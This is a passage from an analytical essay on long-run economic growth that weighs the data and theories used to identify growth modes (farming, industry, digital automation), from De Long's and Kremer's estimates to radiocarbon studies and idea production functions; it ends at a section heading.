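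Roodman's model assigns probabilities, so he could test it by fitting it only to data up to a given date and then checking how unusual the next observation was. World product in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of what the model predicted from data up to 1700. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the model had by then been fitted to the earlier growth. If the model were right, the probability that any particular three observations in a row would all be that high is one in a thousand. The four observations since 1990 were all low relative to the model's predictions. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

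The model's forecast has the same weakness. It puts the median date for infinite output at 2047, give or take 16 years, and the probability that output never explodes at about 1 in 10^69. Setting shocks aside, an economy on course for infinite output in 2047 should have been growing by more than 6 percent a year in 2019, but actual growth had averaged 3.7 percent since 2000. Roodman takes the projection only as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than its recent record suggests, so output could rise sharply or collapse.

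Roodman's test shows that smooth acceleration with independent shocks doesn't account for the industrial era. It doesn't show that Hanson's curves would have done better on the same test, since Hanson reported average errors for them but no probabilities. A fair comparison would fit both models to the data up to successive dates and compare the probabilities they gave to what came next, with a penalty for the extra parameters in Hanson's model. Even then, there would be only one well-recorded change of mode to test them on.

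The data may not support such a contest. Karnofsky notes on Cold Takes that the case for acceleration is disputed, citing the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who argues that figures for ancient and medieval times are too poor to show whether growth sped up before the Industrial Revolution. In a passage that Roodman quotes, the compilers of the standard population estimates half-jokingly admit that they occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky". A twofold error in the population of the year 1 would be enough to turn a slowdown into a speedup. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* shows how sensitive projections are to the data used. Extending the trend from the years 0 to 500 gives infinite output between 1700 and 2000, the trend from 500 to 1000 gives a date around 2100, and the trend from 1300 to 1950 gives the later twentieth century.

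Garfinkel is not convinced by steady modes either. Leaving smooth acceleration aside, he thinks growth before industry was most likely irregular, with a rough upper limit on its rate. The criterion would then need rewording, because each transition would have raised that limit rather than a constant rate. He has also gathered radiocarbon evidence that farming brought distinct accelerations in separate regions, which favours episodes of some kind over one smooth curve.

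Karnofsky's best guess is that the past is "a reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with acceleration, but he is far from confident of it. He adds that the choice between smooth acceleration and separate modes matters less for forecasts than one might expect, since Hanson's extrapolation also leads to very fast growth this century and to physical limits soon after. Roodman notes that a series of modes, each about a hundred times as fast as the last and lasting a similar number of doublings, also compresses all later history into a finite time. The dispute therefore doesn't need to be settled to judge whether another speedup is possible. It does need to be settled to claim that machine intelligence would start a new mode, because a smooth growth curve has no distinct modes.

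### Growth in straight lines

Both sides assume that growth within an ordinary period is at least exponential. Thomas Philippon disputes this for total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital don't explain. In *Additive Growth* he finds that productivity rises by a constant amount each year, not a constant percentage. If so, its growth rate slowly falls even when nothing has gone wrong, and an economy would need a series of improvements to keep the rate steady. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) report strong evidence for the additive pattern in the United States, from a statistical comparison that favoured it even when they initially assumed it was unlikely.

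Philippon's model still has jumps. He uses statistical tests to locate changes in the yearly increment, and finds them in the late 1600s, in the early 1800s and around 1930. The blog The Roots of Progress connects the last two with railways and the electrification of factories, and describes the earliest as harder to explain. Philippon briefly suggests that such breaks arrive at random, with a chance of half a percent to 1 percent a year. That would mean one every century or two, far more often than new growth modes appear on Hanson's list. The tests are objective, but the breaks they identify include electrification, which Hanson would treat as an innovation inside the industrial mode. One reason for the difference is that the tests are applied to productivity, while Hanson's modes are defined by the growth of total output.

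## Which quantity has to speed up

Measures other than productivity and total output can also give different lists of modes. Some measures speed up around the start of farming and others don't, and the dates they give for the start of modern growth differ by centuries.

Besides population, world product and productivity, writers on long-run growth use product per head and energy capture. Energy capture is the energy people take from their surroundings as food, fuel and so on, usually measured per person per day.

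Direct measurements of all five quantities start late. Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, points out that no country held a modern census before the late eighteenth century. The economist Angus Maddison's estimates of world product per head, which most later work relies on, draw on national accounts and similar records only from around 1820. English records of wages and population allow estimates of productivity back to about 1250. All earlier figures are inferred, usually with an assumption about how the economy grew.

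### From head counts to world product

*How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (What We Owe the Future, 2023) lists only two serious attempts to estimate very long-run world growth, Maddison's and De Long's. Our World in Data's long series, which uses Maddison's figures, begins in the year 1, long after farming began. Anyone who wants a single output series that covers the start of both farming and industry therefore depends on De Long.

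De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, started with population figures compiled by Michael Kremer and with Maddison's product per head since 1820. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each additional percentage point of annual population growth went with about $1,165 more product per head, in 1990 prices. De Long took this as a Malthusian relation and inverted it to infer income from population growth.

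Before a later adjustment, De Long's method gives $340 per head a million years ago, when population hardly grew. Around 3000 BC population was growing by about 0.07 percent a year, which adds about $80 and brings his figure to $420. Multiplying that by 14 million people gives world product.

Before 1820, then, the series contains no measurements of output. Faster population growth raises its output estimates both by adding people and by increasing the income the formula assigns to each person. The series also can't test the Malthusian theory, because De Long assumed the theory to build it. His second version fixes income per person at $115 until 1500, so up to that date it is just the population series multiplied by $115.

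De Long is open about this, writing in Equitable Growth's 2014 reprint of *Estimates of World GDP* that "lacking data, we can make data up out of thin air". Skeletons give him an independent check on the level of income, but not on how fast total output was growing. They show that men in preindustrial farming societies averaged about 63 inches tall, compared with 69 inches both before farming and today, which suggests that they were poor and badly fed.

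The population figures also contain a circularity. According to Hanson, Kremer's numbers back to 10,000 BC come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Guinnane found that most of the atlas's figures before 1500 are little more than guesses. For Burma, McEvedy and Jones cite a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871, yet they give populations back to 400 BC. They assigned the same growth between the years 1 and 1000 to 35 percent of countries. They defended their world total for the year 1 because it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that they thought everyone accepted.

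Hanson later fitted exponential curves to a series descended from these figures, so the good fit for the farming era partly reflects what McEvedy and Jones assumed. Ashraf and Galor also used population densities from the atlas to test the Malthusian theory. De Long notes that other population estimates are close to Kremer's, but that this doesn't make them correct. Guinnane attributes some of the agreement to McEvedy and Jones adjusting their totals to earlier ones.

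### New goods and the break at 1800

De Long's preferred series also adjusts for the wider choice of goods. Maddison's method values past output at recent prices and does not count this benefit. De Long objects that he would be very unhappy to keep his income but lose everything invented since 1800, yet by Maddison's method he would be no poorer. He estimates that about three-quarters of spending in the 1990s went on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800. In some growth models, real output is proportional to purchasing power multiplied by the number of goods available, so he adds a further fourfold rise in output per head since 1800. He calls this choice "somewhat arbitrary" and also reports the series without the adjustment.

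The growth rates below, in percent a year, follow from his tables.

| Period | Population | World product without new goods | World product with new goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 5000–3000 BC | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 3000 BC–AD 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 1–1500 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 1500–1700 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 1700–1800 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 1800–1850 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 1.45 |
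| 1850–1900 | 0.61 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 1950–2000 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 4.7 |

Without the adjustment for new goods, growth rises in every period after 1500, with no unusual jump at 1800. With it, growth more than doubles at 1800 because De Long starts counting new goods then. Printed books and spectacles were also new goods, but the adjustment leaves them out because they came earlier.

Hanson used the estimates of world product that include new goods, which grew 234-fold between 1800 and 2000. Without new goods, world product grew 59-fold. Both versions show a jump in growth from farming to industry, since even on the lower figures growth after 1950 was about fifty times the farming rate. Including new goods has more effect on the shape and date of the changeover, which Hanson needed an extra curve to reproduce.

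This problem is likely to affect any later growth mode too. World product counts goods at the prices people pay, so it largely misses the benefits of new or free goods. These benefits could grow enormously without a jump in measured growth. Correcting for them requires a judgement about how much variety is worth, and a correction as large as De Long's can create the jump by itself.

### Did farming raise the growth rate?

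In De Long's figures, population growth rises about twelvefold after 5000 BC, several thousand years after the first farms in the Middle East. That date depends heavily on the population in 5000 BC, which is uncertain. Most authorities put it at about 5 million, but Blaxter puts it about eight times higher. If Blaxter is right, the speedup had already happened by 5000 BC and growth was very slow for the next four thousand years.

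Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, estimated past population from radiocarbon dates instead of historical guesses. More people leave behind more charcoal, bone and other datable material, so the number of radiocarbon dates from a period is a rough guide to relative population. They collected 7,986 dates from Wyoming and Colorado and dropped 86 with very large errors. Each remaining date is a range of likely years, so they added up the ranges and corrected the total because older material is more likely to have decayed. They then fitted an exponential curve to the period from 13,000 to 6,000 years ago, when everyone in the region lived by foraging.

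The foragers' population grew by 0.041 percent a year, give or take 0.003, and doubled about every 1,700 years. Radiocarbon studies gave similar rates for Australia, for North America as a whole and for European societies taking up farming. The authors concluded that farming had not raised the long-run growth rate, and suggested that world climate or human biology had controlled it. The anthropologist Robert Bettinger accepted the comparison in a commentary, *Prehistoric hunter–gatherer population growth rates rival those of agriculturalists* (2016).

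If they are right, the accepted list of growth modes has a serious problem. These foragers multiplied more than a hundred times as fast as the foragers in Hanson's fit, and about half as fast as his farmers. Most of the jump he attributes to farming would then be due to the warmer, steadier climate after the last ice age.

The evidence isn't strong enough for that conclusion. The foraging rate comes mainly from one region, on a continent settled fairly recently, so some of the growth may come from people filling empty land. The fitted period also leaves out the years between 6,000 and 3,000 years ago, when the same region's numbers levelled off and then fell. Long averages can also hide a speedup. Zahid and colleagues cite a separate world population series that grew by 0.043 percent a year between 12,000 and 2,000 years ago, but Kremer's figures also average about 0.04 percent from 10,000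 BC to the year 1, even though their growth speeds up enormously over that period. The separate series also isn't fully independent, since Guinnane notes that its source database draws on McEvedy and Jones.

The radiocarbon record also contains swings lasting centuries, in which population grew or declined at more than ten times the long-run rate. A farming boom could be one of them. Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014), in *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, compared radiocarbon dates with the proportion of young people among skeletons in European cemeteries, a sign of high birth rates. Both showed faster growth after farming arrived. Zahid and colleagues reply that cemeteries don't reveal death rates, which may have risen too. They calculate that a rise from 4.11 to 4.15 births per woman would double the long-run growth rate, so births and deaths must have stayed nearly equal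 for growth to remain at 0.04 percent. On that account, farming raised the number of people a region could feed, and growth then returned to its old rate, a level effect rather than a growth effect.

Other regions don't settle the matter. In Kyushu, in southern Japan, *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* dates a change in population growth to about a century after the first rice farming, but the period it covers is too short to show whether the new rate lasted. In eastern North America, population growth came before farming. Archaeology's *Study Suggests Population Growth Spurred Plant Domestication* (2016) reports work by Brian Codding and Elic Weitzel, based on more than 3,500 radiocarbon dates, which found that the population nearly doubled about 6,900 years ago and kept rising quickly until 5,200 years ago, shortly before people domesticated local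 plants. Farming can't have caused that growth, though the growth may have been a reason people began to farm.

### When English growth began

Industry has far better records, but its date also depends on the measure. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated English productivity from 1250 to 1870 using wages and population. In their simplest version,

*w* = φ + *a* − α*l*

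where *w*, *a* and *l* are the logarithms of the real wage, productivity and the number of workers, and φ is a constant. This is the Malthusian wage equation again, but α now measures how strongly extra workers lower the wage. To find α, they used the Black Death, which killed so many people that other influences on wages between 1340 and 1360 were probably minor. Their estimate of 0.70 means that a 10 percent fall in population raised wages by about 7 percent. Any change in wages that population can't explain is then a change in productivity.

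Between 1300 and 1450 the English population halved and wages rose. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly back to their 1300 levels. If people had learned to produce much more, wages in 1630 would have been higher. After 1630, wages and population began to rise together. In the full model, productivity growth is zero before 1600, 2 percent a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5 percent a decade from 1810 to 1860. The most likely date for the change is 1600, but the simple model gives only a 60 percent chance that it came before 1640.

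The size of the later speedup in productivity depends on how much growth the model attributes to other factors. In the simple version, productivity grows by 19 percent a decade after 1810. Adding capital reduces this to 16 percent, and allowing land to matter less, as coal replaced animals and firewood as a source of power, reduces it to 5 percent. Bouscasse and colleagues say that whether to call this last change productivity or a change in the economy's structure depends on how detailed a model one wants. The choice matters for identifying growth modes because escaping the limits of land is one of the things that might make industry a new mode. If productivity were the only test, a more detailed model could remove most of the speedup.

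Other measures of the same country give other dates. Broadberry and colleagues find slow, steady growth in British product per head from 1270. But product per head can rise after a plague because each survivor has more land, so it is a poor guide to when people began producing more from the same resources. Gregory Clark's productivity series, built from wages, rents and returns on capital, is no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity almost doubled between 1500 and 1850. England is among the best-documented countries of the period, so disagreements this large suggest that dates for the rest of the world deserve little confidence.

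### Energy as a measure

Energy capture can be measured without prices. In *Prosperity in the Very Long Run*, Morris (2022) used archaeology, written sources and observations of recent societies to estimate peak energy capture per person, the highest level any region had reached, over the last sixteen thousand years. He was improving on a 1971 estimate by Earl Cook, who gave no sources for his range of about 2,000 kilocalories a day for early humans to 230,000 for North Americans.

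Growth in Morris's series speeds up four times: around 6000 BC with ploughs, 3000 BC with the first governments, 1600 with intercontinental trade and 1800 with fossil fuels. Energy capture also fell for centuries after about AD 100 and didn't regain Roman levels until about 1100, in China. Morris uses these changes to dispute the view that living standards barely changed before 1800. He agrees that food and health improved little, but estimates from excavated houses that people's other goods roughly tripled between 4000 BC and 1500.

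Morris's figures don't fit Hanson's list neatly, because by this measure the first governments mark a new mode as plausibly as ploughs do. The figures are also not enough on their own. They describe only the leading region, and because they are per person, they leave out farming's main effect, which was to increase the population. Morris also regards efficient use of energy as part of prosperity, but a series for energy captured can't show it. Someone who replaces an open fire with a good stove may capture less energy and be better off.

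### World totals and local beginnings

If English productivity did start growing in 1600, the growth was too small to detect in the world total. England had about 5 million people in 1630, roughly 1 percent of humanity. Productivity growth of 0.2 percent a year in 1 percent of the world adds about 0.002 percentage points to world growth, far less than the error in any estimate for the period. A rule that a mode starts only when the world total speeds up will therefore date the mode long after the process behind it began.

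A local speedup can't be enough either. Historians have found long periods of growth that eventually faded in ancient Greece and Rome, Song China, the Islamic world and the Dutch Republic. Bouscasse and colleagues show how this can happen in a Malthusian economy. In preindustrial England, population responded so slowly to income that it took more than a century to recover half of the loss from a plague. Modest productivity growth could therefore keep wages high for centuries before population caught up. An observer partway through such a period would have seen a country growing unusually fast for generations, much like England in 1700.

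The most workable rule is to count a mode only after a lasting speedup in the world total, and to date its beginning from the place or sector where the growth started. Every mode then has two dates, one for the start of the growth and one for the speedup in the world total. The rule can't identify a new mode early, because we have to wait to see whether the growth lasts. World product is the best total for the industrial era. For farming, population is the only evidence, and calling it world product adds no information.

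| Series | Where its early figures come from | Speedup around farming | Speedup around industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population | Mostly guesses before censuses | After 5000 BC, or earlier on Blaxter's figure | Gradual from 1500 |
| Radiocarbon dates, Wyoming and Colorado compared with Europe | Counts of dated remains | None that lasted | Not covered |
| Radiocarbon dates and cemeteries, Europe | Dated remains and young skeletons | After farming arrived, from about 7000 BC | Not covered |
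| World product | Population, with income inferred from its growth | After 5000 BC (4700 BC in Hanson's first fit) | Gradual from 1500, with a jump at 1800 if new goods count (1903 or 2020 in Hanson's fits) |
| World product per head, De Long's fixed-income version | Assumed constant until 1500 | None, by assumption | After 1500 |
| Product per head, Britain | Historical estimates of output | Not covered | No clear break; slow growth from 1270 |
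| Productivity, England | Wages and population | Not covered | 1600, then faster from 1810 |
| Peak energy capture per person | Archaeology, texts and comparison with recent societies | 6000 BC and again at 3000 BC | 1600 and again at 1800 |

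## A new feedback loop between output and inputs

Growth figures can show that an economy sped up, but not why. The second criterion is about the cause, and by it a new growth mode begins when output starts to increase an input that it did not increase before. Inputs are the land, labour, tools and knowledge that people use to produce things. Some inputs, which Davidson calls accumulable, grow when output grows. For example, a good harvest can feed more children, who later work the fields, or it can pay for a mill.

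Herding is a simple example. Herders can keep some of their calves instead of slaughtering them and so own a larger herd, which makes part of one year's output an input to the next. Hunters who kill more deer this year will not find more deer next year. Such a loop changes the growth of a whole economy only if it is strong enough, and economists have worked out how strong it must be.

### How ideas accumulate

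Technology differs from workers, land and machines in these loops because any number of people can use the same idea at once, as when two factories share a design. Doubling the other three inputs therefore doubles an economy's output without any new ideas, and doubling the stock of ideas as well more than doubles output.

An idea production function is an equation for how quickly that stock grows. The economist Charles Jones proposed the general form, which Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, applied to the whole of human history:

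dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is the amount added to it each year, L is the number of potential inventors and δ is how productive each of them is. The exponent λ describes what happens when more people look for ideas. If λ is 1, twice as many people find twice as many ideas. It is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work, and above 1 if they gain from contact and specialisation. The exponent φ is positive if earlier discoveries make later ones easier, and negative if the easy discoveries have already been made.

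Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ × L^λ / A^(1 − φ). If the number of inventors stays constant, the path of this rate depends on φ. When φ = 1, A drops out and technology grows at a steady rate. When φ is below 1, the growth rate falls as technology advances. At φ = 0, for instance, technology rises by the same amount every year, which is the additive pattern Philippon found for productivity. When φ is above 1, growth is hyperbolic.

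If the number of inventors grows by n a year and φ is less than 1, the growth rate of technology settles at λn/(1 − φ). At that rate, the additional inventors offset the increasing difficulty of raising technology by another 1 percent. If the number of inventors stops rising, growth fades.

Steady growth is therefore hard to explain. With a fixed number of inventors, growth eventually stagnates if φ is 0.99 and explodes if φ is 1.01, and there is no obvious reason for φ to be exactly 1. Davidson found that many popular theories of steady growth depend on a parameter having an exact value like this.

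### Kremer's loop through population

Kremer closed the loop by letting technology determine the number of inventors. In a Malthusian economy with a fixed amount of land, output is A × L^(1 − β), where β is land's share of output, perhaps a third. Income per head is then A / L^β. Since it always returns to the same level, L^β stays proportional to A. With β at a third, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually supports 3 percent more people. Combining this with the idea production function gives

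growth rate of population = constant × L^(λ − β(1 − φ))

Kremer's simplest version sets both λ and φ to 1, so the exponent is also 1 and the growth rate of population is proportional to population itself. A population twice as large therefore doubles in half the time. More ideas yield more output, which feeds more people, who have more ideas. Growth can accelerate even if earlier discoveries don't make later ones easier, because the exponent is still two-thirds when λ = 1 and φ = 0.

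| Number of potential inventors | φ below 1 | φ equal to 1 | φ above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Growth fades | Steady growth | Hyperbolic |
| Grows at a fixed rate n, whatever output does | Steady growth at λn/(1 − φ) | Growth rate keeps rising | Hyperbolic |
| Rises with output (Malthusian) | Hyperbolic if λ is above β(1 − φ), steady if equal, fading if below | Hyperbolic | Hyperbolic |

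The last row doesn't fit easily with Hanson's list of modes. A closed loop gives steady growth only if λ equals β(1 − φ) exactly. With λ = 1 and β = 1/3, φ would have to be −2, so an inventor would add only a quarter as much after each doubling of technology. If farming was a long period of steady growth, either ideas must have become harder to find at exactly the right rate, or something outside the model must have held growth back.

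The strength of the loop also depends on β. Bouscasse and colleagues' estimate for preindustrial England implies a β of about 0.7. With λ = 1 and φ = 0, this lowers the exponent from two-thirds to 0.3, so growth accelerates much more slowly.

Kremer's equation fits population history well until about 1960, but that history can't show which loop was at work. Kremer points out that population would have followed the same path if ideas had produced further ideas without any help from population, with λ = 0 and φ of about 4. He rejects this alternative because technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, and with φ = 4 its growth rate should then have risen eightfold. He assumes that productivity grows by 2 percent a year and population by 1 percent in the countries that do most of the research. From these figures and the long-run record, he gets φ = 2/5 and λ = 6/5.

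### Regions cut off by rising seas

Kremer also tested the model on places that could not exchange ideas. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded land bridges and almost ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. If these regions began with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones had more potential inventors and should have been further ahead by 1500, when European voyages had just renewed contact.

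In 1500, the regions ranked in the same order by technology as by size. The Old World had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, with farming, cities and elaborate calendars, and then Australia, whose people were hunters and gatherers. The Tasmanians lacked even Australian tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower. On Flinders Island, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculates that if technology had nothing to do with initial population, the four inhabited regions would have had a 1 in 24 chance of falling in this order, and all five a 1 in 120 chance.

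Kremer then adjusted the model to match the Old World's population density, assuming equal land quality everywhere, and calculated what the model implied for the other regions.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | People per km² in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
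| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The model starts every region at 0.031 people per square kilometre and correctly predicts that density in Australia and Tasmania would hardly change. But it predicts less than a sixth of the estimated density of the Americas. Matching the Old World also requires population growth to respond to population about six times as strongly as in Kremer's estimates from world data. Kremer attributes part of these gaps to poor data and to treating sub-Saharan Africa as fully connected to the rest of the Old World.

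The test covers only four or five regions, and large land masses differ from small ones in more than their number of inventors. Davidson notes that Eurasia seems to have started with more plants and animals suitable for domestication than Australia, which might by itself explain why Australians had not taken up farming. Tasmania and mainland Australia make a better comparison because they were once joined, but they are only one pair. The test supports a link between population and technology but does not show how strong it is.

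### The fall in birth rates

The loop works only while extra output produces extra people. In Kremer's fuller model, this link eventually fails because population can grow only so fast, while technology keeps accelerating. Income per head then rises, and above a certain income people have fewer children. Possible reasons Kremer mentions include the higher wages parents give up when they spend time raising children, and greater spending on education.

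This fall in birth rates as countries grow richer is called the demographic transition. Davidson dates it to about 1880 in the leading economies. Since then, extra output in those economies has made people richer and better educated, but not more numerous. World population continued to accelerate until the 1960s because birth rates in much of the world fell later.

Industry is therefore a hard case for the criterion. It is the fastest mode on Hanson's list, and in his four-curve fit it began to dominate in 1903, about two decades after its population loop started to fail in the richest countries. If strong loops cause fast growth, we might have expected the growth rate to fall.

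Kremer's estimates suggest why it didn't. With λ = 6/5 and φ = 2/5, technology accelerates as long as population responds to output. If the number of inventors instead grows by 1 percent a year regardless of output, technology grows by a steady 2 percent. If their number stops growing, each doubling of technology cuts its growth rate by about a third. A strong loop makes growth accelerate, but the growth rate also depends on how many people the loop has already added. Kremer's series puts world population at 360 million in 1300 and 1.6 billion in 1900. When the loop broke, growth stopped accelerating, but the large population and its high rate of invention remained.

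### Candidates for a replacement loop

Capital is the most obvious replacement for labour in the feedback loop. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) distinguishes the Malthusian and industrial ages by which input people can reproduce. In the Malthusian age, labour was reproducible and land was scarce. In the industrial age, capital is reproducible, and labour grows so slowly and so independently of output that economists usually take it as given.

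But capital's loop is weak by itself. If capital earns a third of output, doubling the number of machines while keeping the same workers and technology raises output by only 26 percent. Savings also rise by about 26 percent, while the cost of replacing worn-out machines doubles, so growth fades. Capital does amplify growth from other sources. With the same one-third share, productivity growth of 1 percent a year eventually leads to output growth of 1.5 percent a year.

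Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, described two modes of investment with different limits. In the familiar slow mode, people's impatience to consume limits how much they save and so sets the rate of return. In the fast mode, returns are so high that only the world's wealth limits investment. Both modes have the same loop from output to capital, so by the criterion's wording, moving from slow to fast would not start a new loop.

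Research is the other main candidate. Jakub Growiec (2023), in *What will drive global economic growth in the digital age?*, identifies research and development as the main engine of growth since the start of the industrial era. Output pays for research, but this closes the loop only if higher output buys more research, such as better laboratories or more people trained to work in them. It may not, because people do most research and their wages rise with output per head. Suppose a country always spends 3 percent of its output on research. If output per head doubles, the research budget doubles, but so does the cost of a researcher, so the country employs as many researchers as before.

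Davidson gives about a 75 percent chance that population growth ultimately explains recent steady growth in income per head. On this account, the number of researchers has risen exponentially for reasons other than rising output, and nothing has fully replaced the old loop. Growiec shows in *Industry 4.0?* that research equipment and technology can together sustain exponential growth even with a constant population and only partial automation. This requires new technology to help research more than it helps ordinary production. It isn't known whether this condition holds, and some economists argue that ideas are becoming harder to find.

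### One economy with several regimes

Oded Galor, who tested the Malthusian theory with Ashraf, offers education as a third candidate. His unified growth theory, developed with David Weil, uses one set of equations for both the Malthusian era and modern growth. A larger population brings faster technical change. While change is slow, schooling has little value and parents use extra income to have more children. When change becomes fast enough, people who can learn new methods earn more, so parents have fewer children and educate them better. Educated people then speed up technical change further.

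In this theory, technical change gradually speeds up until it passes a critical rate, and a feedback loop through schooling then replaces the one through births. Modern growth therefore starts without an outside event. Davidson also thinks the theory might explain why growth stays steady, since faster growth lowers the birth rate, which slows growth.

Hansen and Prescott (2002), in *Malthus to Solow*, explain the change without education. Their economy produces a single good, and people know two ways to make it. The Malthus technology needs land, labour and capital. The Solow technology, named after the growth theorist Robert Solow, needs only labour and capital, but at first it is too expensive for anyone to use. If capital accounts for a share *a* of its costs, producing one unit with it costs

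(r/a)^a × (w/(1 − a))^(1 − a) / S

where r is the rental price of capital, w is the wage and S is the productivity of the Solow technology. In a Malthusian economy r and w barely change, so this cost falls only as S improves. Suppose that a unit initially costs eight times what it will sell for, and that S rises by 0.1 percent a year. The technology then lies unused for about 2,080 years before it pays. Once firms adopt it, output can grow without more land, and population growth does less to hold down living standards.

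Hansen and Prescott describe the transition as inevitable if productivity keeps rising, and as involving no change in the structure of the economy. This is a problem for the criterion because no new loop appears. People could already accumulate capital before the transition, but the existing loop becomes much stronger once land no longer limits output. If the model is right, the criterion should also count a large increase in the strength of an existing loop. The model does not explain why people would keep improving a method that nobody uses.

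Both theories describe an economy that moves in one direction. In Day and Walter's *Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*, population, technology and social infrastructure interact, and a phase of growth can either lead to another or collapse. Day and Walter calculate the chances of different sequences of phases. On this view, the order of foraging, farming and industry is only one of several that could have occurred.

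### Why a faster mode did not start earlier

Hanson suggests that a mode needs a minimum scale. Adding the loss of knowledge to Kremer's simplest equation is one way to model what happens below it. If people forget a fraction μ of their technology each year, technology grows at the rate δL − μ, so it improves only when population is above μ/δ and decays below that level. Archaeological evidence shows that Tasmanians once made bone tools and later lost the skill. Kremer thinks such losses matter for a few isolated groups but not much for the world as a whole. Growiec's *Industry 4.0?* attributes a long decline in the rate of loss to writing, printing and later digital storage, which would have lowered the minimum population.

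Hanson also proposes a version based on chance, in which the number of opportunities to discover a new mode is proportional to the size of the economy. In an economy that grows exponentially, half of all attempts then come in the latest doubling, so discovery is likely to come at roughly a particular scale. In the central 80 percent of cases, the economy's size at the time of discovery varies by a factor of about 22. That is four and a half doublings, which take a farming economy nearly 4,000 years. Under this explanation, the industrial mode could easily have begun in Roman times or not have begun yet.

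Scale alone also doesn't explain where industry began. In Kremer's figures for 1600, China has 160 million people and Europe 100 million, and England was only a small part of Europe. Kremer argues that ideas spread, so the relevant population is everyone whose inventions can reach a place. He notes that Belgium is rich because it can use other people's inventions, not because Belgians invented so much. This explains why a small country can lead, but not why England did.

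In *Enlarging the Bounds of Human Empire*, De Long argues that growth was slow before 1500 because the elites who controlled society's resources gained more from force and fraud than from investing in growth. He rejects scale as the explanation because there were plenty of easy improvements to make. On this view, L in the idea production function was large enough but δ was small. The theories are hard to tell apart because a growing population, cheaper machines and better institutions could all have pushed the same economy past a critical point at about the same time.

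### Growiec's eras

Other writers identify a separate mechanism for each era. In *Hardware and Software*, Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024) divide inputs into hardware, which performs physical actions, and software, which supplies the instructions. Hardware includes muscles as well as machines, and software includes human thought as well as computer code. Production needs both, but within each, machines can take over work that people do. Machines have replaced muscle on a large scale since about 1800, which the paper calls mechanisation, and code has been replacing human thought since about 1980, which it calls automation.

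This scheme fits the criterion well. Output can buy machines, so mechanisation made physical work an input that can be accumulated. Automation has begun to do the same for mental work, because output can also buy the computers that run code. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) distinguishes human thinking, which scales with population, from digital software, which scales with computing power and can therefore grow per person. But as long as some essential mental tasks still need people, human thinking limits output and the new loop remains weak.

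Taken literally, the loop criterion would count the start of the digital era as a new mode, but a test based on a lasting jump in growth would not, because growth has not jumped. Growiec and colleagues observe that data volume and processing power double every two or three years, while world product takes 20 to 30 years to double. They estimate that people's growing skills and education contributed most to growth in the United States between 1968 and 2019, followed by digital software. They forecast that growth will become about ten times faster if machines eventually take over all production.

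Robert Gordon, by contrast, treats computers as the third wave of the Industrial Revolution. Growiec objects that computers process information, which many people can use at once, and so affect growth differently from engines. But Growiec and colleagues place AI within the digital era, comparing it to electricity and the internal combustion engine, which drove the second wave of the industrial era.

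### Counting loops

Feedback loops have no natural boundaries, so this criterion may identify one growth mode or dozens. Kremer's equation covers the whole period from the first toolmakers to the twentieth century with a single loop, so it puts foragers and farmers in the same regime and represents the invention of farming as a large rise in the technology level A. His tests for a break in 1800 find none in the full series, but they can find one if the series ends in 1960.

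An economy described in finer detail has far more feedback loops than growth modes. Draught animals help grow the fodder that feeds more draught animals, and people use iron tools to mine iron. In each of these loops, output increases an input, but few of them have a clear starting date. Even Growiec's lists vary. *The Digital Era, Viewed From a Perspective of Millennia of Economic Growth* has four eras, each adding a "previously inactive dimension" of development. His later book, *Accelerating Economic Growth*, has five revolutions, including a cognitive one and a scientific one.

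The best reply is to measure a loop's strength instead of asking whether it is new. If land earns a third of output, doubling every other input with unchanged technology raises output by 59 percent. If land's share falls to a twentieth, the same doubling raises output by 93 percent. Economists can estimate such shares from rents and wages without knowing future growth. A cheaper iron tool changes them very little, so this test would exclude most small loops. The cutoff is still a choice, as Davidson's 30 percent is for explosive growth, and nobody has comparable figures for the change from foraging to farming. Farmers could enlarge their herds, seed stocks and cleared fields, so the loop plausibly became stronger, but this is a guess.

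The speed of a feedback loop matters as well as its strength. Population in preindustrial England responded slowly to income, whereas a firm can build a second factory within a few years. Researchers can measure both strength and speed by estimating how much a 10 percent rise in output would eventually increase an input, and how soon. In rich countries today, such a rise would add almost no workers, and that would change only if people could manufacture labour.

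## A new way of producing innovations

By the third criterion, a new growth mode begins when people change how they arrive at new ideas. A stronger feedback loop gives an economy more workers, machines or research funds without necessarily changing this method. In the idea production function, a better method would raise δ, the productivity of each inventor, or φ, which describes how earlier discoveries affect later ones.

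### Kuznets's epochal innovations

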